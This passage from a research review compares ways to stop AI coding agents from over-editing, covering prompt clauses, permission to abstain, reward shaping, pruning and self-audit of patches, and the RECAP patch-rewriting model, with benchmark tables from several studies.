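| Kimi K2.6 | 0.149 | 0.079 | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |

The clause nearly halved GPT-5.5's excess edit distance, which reasoning alone had not changed. But even with the clause, GPT-5.5 over-edited about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did without it, so developers who want small patches may gain more from switching models than from rewording the prompt.

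The higher pass rate is a little surprising, since the clause doesn't mention correctness. One likely reason is that rewriting working code can introduce new mistakes. The clause also implies that most of the function is sound, which was always true here because the researchers had planted one or two small bugs in correct programs. It could mislead the model when a function needs a redesign, but the experiment included no such functions.

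Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.0% | 0.123 | 0.317 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 | 0.249 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 | 0.130 |
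| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 | 0.060 |

The differences in pass rate amount to a few functions out of 400, so they don't establish which wording is safest. The three-line limit also had an unfair advantage because it indicated how small the fix should be. No known fix in this benchmark touches more than two lines. A developer who doesn't yet know the cause of a bug can't set a limit that well.

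Most of these results come from one attempt per function, but the effect also appeared in a smaller check in which three models each attempted 100 functions eight times. The clause lowered their excess edit distance by 17% to 31%.

### Why whole repositories look different

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic about prompts in *Refine After Generation*. They studied 28 automated repair systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. On the issues the systems resolved, all 28 wrote larger patches than the developers did, and the median system changed about 2.2 times as many lines. The researchers then grouped the systems by whether their instructions asked for small patches.

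| Request for a small patch | Lines changed, relative to the developer | Net lines added, relative to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | +209% | +168% |
| Implicit | +50% | +10% |
| None | +191% | +194% |

Systems explicitly asked to keep changes small wrote patches about as large as those from systems without that request. Luo and colleagues conclude that the way a system produces a repair affects patch size far more than the prompt's wording.

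The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the three groups contain different systems, with different models, tools and methods. Nobody ran the same system with and without the request. Teams whose agents write very large patches have the most reason to add an explicit instruction, which would make the instruction look useless even if it helped. A hint is also unlikely to work much better than a direct request, so the groups probably differ in other ways that matter.

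The two studies also measured different things. Zhu and colleagues compared function bodies, whereas Luo and colleagues counted every changed line, including tests and scripts to reproduce the bug. The four systems with the most inflated patches also left such files in them most often. An agent could follow an instruction to keep the fix small and still add a long test.

The other patterns that Luo and colleagues found have the same weakness, because the comparisons behind them don't isolate a single feature. Systems that revise a patch repeatedly produced far larger patches than those that don't (+406% against +96%). Systems that show the model code organized by structure, such as functions and classes, produced smaller patches (+73%) than systems that show it a fixed window of text (+300%). Both features are good candidates for an experiment.

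So there is good evidence that the preservation clause works on short functions, but it has not had a fair test in repositories. It could work less well there, because Zhu and colleagues asked for a single reply, while a coding agent reads the request and then works through dozens of files and test results before it finishes. Goel and colleagues planned to test preservation prompts in repositories and predicted that the prompts would reduce the unneeded code in agents' fixes by at least 20%, but they never ran the test.

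### Permission to do nothing

Asking an agent for a small edit doesn't cover the case where the code needs no edit. Gloaguen and colleagues tried four prompts on FixedBench, where the agent receives a bug report for a repository that already contains the fix. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code unchanged.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
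| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or abstain | 80.5% | 88.5% |

An "abstain or fix" prompt, which told the agent to reproduce the bug and said it could leave the code unchanged if there was nothing to fix, reduced edits to correct code. Telling the agent only to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini edited correct code more often. The "abstain or fix" prompt still helped when the researchers removed the repository's history and made the agent set up its own environment. On ordinary issues where the bug was still present, the models resolved at least as many with this prompt as without it.

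The prompt did have a side effect on the 150 issues where the code contained a weaker model's incorrect fix and still needed work.

| Result on incorrectly fixed code | Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | Abstain or fix | GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | Abstain or fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly left the code alone | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Resolved the issue | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

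With the prompt, the share of cases in which Sonnet 4.6 edited the code fell by about 11 percentage points, while its resolve rate fell by less than three, which is within the margin of error. Most of the prevented edits would probably have failed anyway. But a false report that a bug is gone can do more harm than a failed fix, because someone may close the issue, so a developer using this prompt should ask for evidence, such as a test that would fail if the bug were still there.

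### Efficiency instructions and rule files

Weinberger and Hozez tested a longer instruction that covers both searching and editing. They told the agent to start with the failing test, open more files only when the evidence justifies it, avoid unrelated cleanup, "make the smallest sufficient change" and stop once the acceptance criteria are met.

On clearly specified tasks, this instruction was harmless but helped little. It roughly halved GLM-5.2's reasoning but barely changed that of the other five open-weight models in the main experiment. The number of edits and test runs stayed the same. However, the baseline prompt already specified which file to edit and when to stop, so the instruction had little to improve. It might have helped more with a vaguer request.

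With the same wording, Sonnet 5 failed three of five runs on an ambiguous task. The difference from the comparison runs, which had no failures, could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.17), but the instruction is a credible cause because the model did not read the requirements file. Weinberger and Hozez recommend explicitly requiring the model to inspect the repository when the specification is incomplete. They also suggest replacing demands for certainty with a rule to run the relevant tests after the last edit, and to rerun them only after another change or a failure. They based both recommendations on their results but did not compare these wordings in the study.

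Anthropic's anti-over-engineering prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 lists specific kinds of over-engineering, such as handling errors that can't occur. This targets the right behaviour, since added checks and fallbacks were among the most common problems in the large repairs that Zhu and colleagues examined. But the prompt is vendor advice, and it doesn't show how much smaller the patches become.

After Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's standing instructions in July 2026, newer models did about as well as before on the company's coding evaluations, so they evidently need fewer reminders to write working code. This doesn't show that they need fewer reminders to keep changes small, because an evaluation based on passing tests could give the same score even if patches grew.

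Many developers keep a rule file that the harness loads at the start of each session, with lines such as "keep it simple" or "don't add unnecessary abstractions". No controlled test appears to have measured how such a file affects patch size. The closest evidence comes from Weinberger and Hozez, who added an efficiency policy to the standing instructions in DeepSeek Harness but reported only its effect on cost and success. Developers could test their own rule file by running a few dozen old requests with and without it.

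### Rewarding small edits

A preference built in through training wouldn't depend on the developer remembering to ask. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 4,141 programs with planted bugs. They used reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E & \text{if the repair passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

E is the excess edit distance. A minimal fix scores 0.1. A working fix that also adds a check for a missing value, with an excess of 0.26, scores −0.16, only a little better than failing. If the excess is above 0.3, a working fix scores worse than one that doesn't work.

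The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training favoured the attempts with the highest rewards. When all 16 pass the tests, the smallest repair still gets the highest reward, so the model can learn to keep its changes small even from problems it solves every time.

The researchers compared this with three other training methods. They tested each on 20 types of bug that were not in the training data. They also checked for damage to general coding ability on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

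| Method | What the model learned from | New bug types repaired | Excess edit distance | Change in LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The known minimal fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Fine-tuning on selected repairs | The smallest of its own working repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of its own working repairs, one small and one large | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
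| Reinforcement learning | The reward above | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model repaired 93.2% of bugs of the types in its training data, with almost no excess editing, but fewer than half of the bugs of new types. The training bugs all came from a short list of mechanical changes, so the model could succeed by learning to recognize and reverse those changes without learning to debug. It also had little excess editing on new types, but that result is misleading because it covers only the repairs that worked.

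This comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improved the edits. A second experiment, with exactly one bug per program, included the untrained model, which repaired 74.5% of the programs with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, it repaired 75.3% with an excess of 0.024, so unnecessary editing fell by almost three-quarters with no drop in the share of programs repaired.

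Minimal editing seems to be more a preference than a skill. Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same result by training only a small set of add-on weights and leaving the original model unchanged. The success of the preservation clause also fits this explanation, since the clause can't have taught a model anything new about debugging.

The trained models also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language not used in this training. The 4B model's average repair shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 token edits, and a 14B version's from 40.3 to 34.5. But after training, the 4B model fixed only 7.0% of these bugs and the 14B model 14.5%, slightly fewer than before, so the result covers a small and probably easy subset.

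The planted bugs also made the job easier. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded the model only for keeping edits small, it still repaired 77.5% of the programs, which they attribute largely to the dataset, where a correct solution is one with minimal edits. With feature requests, the smallest change that passes the tests may leave out something the user wanted. The reward also requires a known minimal fix for every training problem, and few real tasks come with one.

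### Other training methods, and a test in repositories

Goel and colleagues cite two related methods for reducing over-editing in single functions. PRepair, from the research by Ke and colleagues on how test-only training changes edits, includes edit size in a reinforcement-learning reward, much as Zhu and colleagues do. PAFT, by Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), uses fine-tuning designed to preserve existing code. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning failed badly on new bug types, so the important test for PAFT is also how it handles bugs unlike those in its training data.

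Of the methods discussed so far, only PRepair was part of the repository experiment by Luo and colleagues. They gave it issues and the relevant code from SWE-bench Verified and asked for concise fixes. PRepair resolved fewer issues than all four established repair systems in the comparison, as did AdaPatcher, another method trained to favour small edits. These two methods and a tool for separating mixed changes lost between 49 and 217 resolved issues per system.

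Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to training on single functions, whose assumptions don't hold in a repository. That is probably part of the reason, but the comparison was also uneven. PRepair and AdaPatcher rely on small models and had to write each fix from scratch, while the four systems used much larger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment shows that these tools can't replace a full coding agent, but it didn't test what would happen if a leading developer penalized unnecessary edits when training a large model.

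### Cleaning up a finished patch

Clean-up works with any model because it starts only after the agent has finished the patch. Goel and colleagues tried three clean-up approaches on successful SWE-bench Verified patches. None used the benchmark's hidden tests for the bug, since a developer wouldn't have them.

In the *self-audit*, the researchers showed a model its own patch, or one by a closely related model, and asked it to justify every block of changes and drop those it couldn't. In *pruning*, a program removed one block at a time, ran the tests the agent had used, and left the block out if they still passed. A stricter version also ran the repository's existing tests. For *early stopping*, the researchers recovered the patch as it stood when the agent's tests first passed.

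In the table, precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed. Both use the stricter standard, which also counts a block as needed if it reproduces behaviour in the developer's patch.

| Method | Patches | Code blocks removed | Precision | Recall | Patches that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 3,031 | 2.0% | – | – | 97.3% |
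| Self-audit | 6,345 | 9.0% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning, agent's tests | 2,495 | 19.7% | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning, agent's and existing tests | 2,495 | 17.1% | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The self-audit is the safer method, but it left almost two-thirds of the unneeded code in place. It broke 1.8% of the patches, a figure that may understate the risk because the audit removed nothing from most of them. If the 1.8% refers to all 6,345 patches, as the paper's wording suggests, the audit broke about 114, or roughly 7% of the 1,540 it changed.

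The models dropped 40.5% of the blocks that added behaviour missing from the developer's version, but only 2.6% of the blocks that the hidden tests required. So a model can often identify an unrequested change in its own patch when asked about it directly.

Pruning found about twice as much of the unneeded code, but even the stricter version broke about one patch in nine. More than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and most of these handled behaviour that no available test covered. The harm probably goes beyond the broken patches, because some removed blocks matched the developer's fix in ways the benchmark doesn't check either. The average share of needed blocks still rose from 0.936 to 0.975 because it counts only the blocks that remain, so a team optimizing for this score could improve it while deleting useful code.

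Pruning also wasn't possible for most patches. More than half of the agents' runs had no test command that the researchers could run separately, and in others the tests didn't pass reliably when checked. With precision this low, pruning is better for pointing reviewers to suspicious blocks than for deleting them automatically. Deleting only blocks that fail both the audit and the tests should remove fewer needed blocks, but it would also miss more unneeded ones. Goel and colleagues don't report results for that combination.

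Early stopping raised the share of needed blocks only from 0.700 to 0.710, because the unneeded code was already in the patch when the tests first passed. Some of the later edits were useful, since 2.7% of the early patches failed the benchmark's tests. Stopping early could still save time and money.

Goel and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, moving the clean-up into training. A developer would strip unneeded blocks from examples of successful agent runs, then fine-tune a model on the leaner versions. The poor results of supervised fine-tuning on planted bugs are a reason for caution, although examples from real repositories would be much more varied. The removal step would also need better tests than most projects have, or the model would learn to leave out useful code.

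### A second model that rewrites the patch

Luo and colleagues tried a more ambitious clean-up by training a model to read the issue, the relevant code and a finished patch, and then write a smaller patch. Their tool, RECAP, uses a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 trained on pairs of bulky and concise patches. For many of the pairs, they had GPT-5.2 inflate a short developer fix with needless helpers, rewrites and special cases. A fifth of the fine-tuning examples drawn from developer fixes in repositories needed no change, to teach the model to leave good patches alone.

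RECAP rewrote the patches produced by the four repair systems. On average, the original patches changed 242% more lines than the developers' patches, and the rewritten ones changed 4% more. The average exaggerates the typical benefit because one system, SWE-agent, originally changed 691% more lines, while Agentless changed 18% more. With RECAP, SWE-agent's figure fell to 25%, and the number of issues it resolved rose by 24.

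Prompting a stronger general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to do the same job worked less well. It also made the patches much smaller, but it lost 29 to 44 resolved issues per system. Training therefore seems to have taught the smaller model which parts it could safely remove, which a request for brevity didn't do.

RECAP also has a version that keeps a rewritten patch only if it passes the tests. This version resolved 23 to 42 more issues per system, but it had two attempts at each issue and appears to have chosen between them using the benchmark's own tests, a reliable check that a developer wouldn't have.

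Even without the tests, RECAP can repair a wrong patch as well as delete code. It also uses a newer model than the four systems did, so some of the additional fixes may come from that model making a fresh attempt. The rewritten patches added about 40% fewer net lines than the developers' own patches, and some of the missing lines could be useful code that the benchmark doesn't test. Luo and colleagues measured size, complexity and test results, but didn't ask maintainers which version they would merge.
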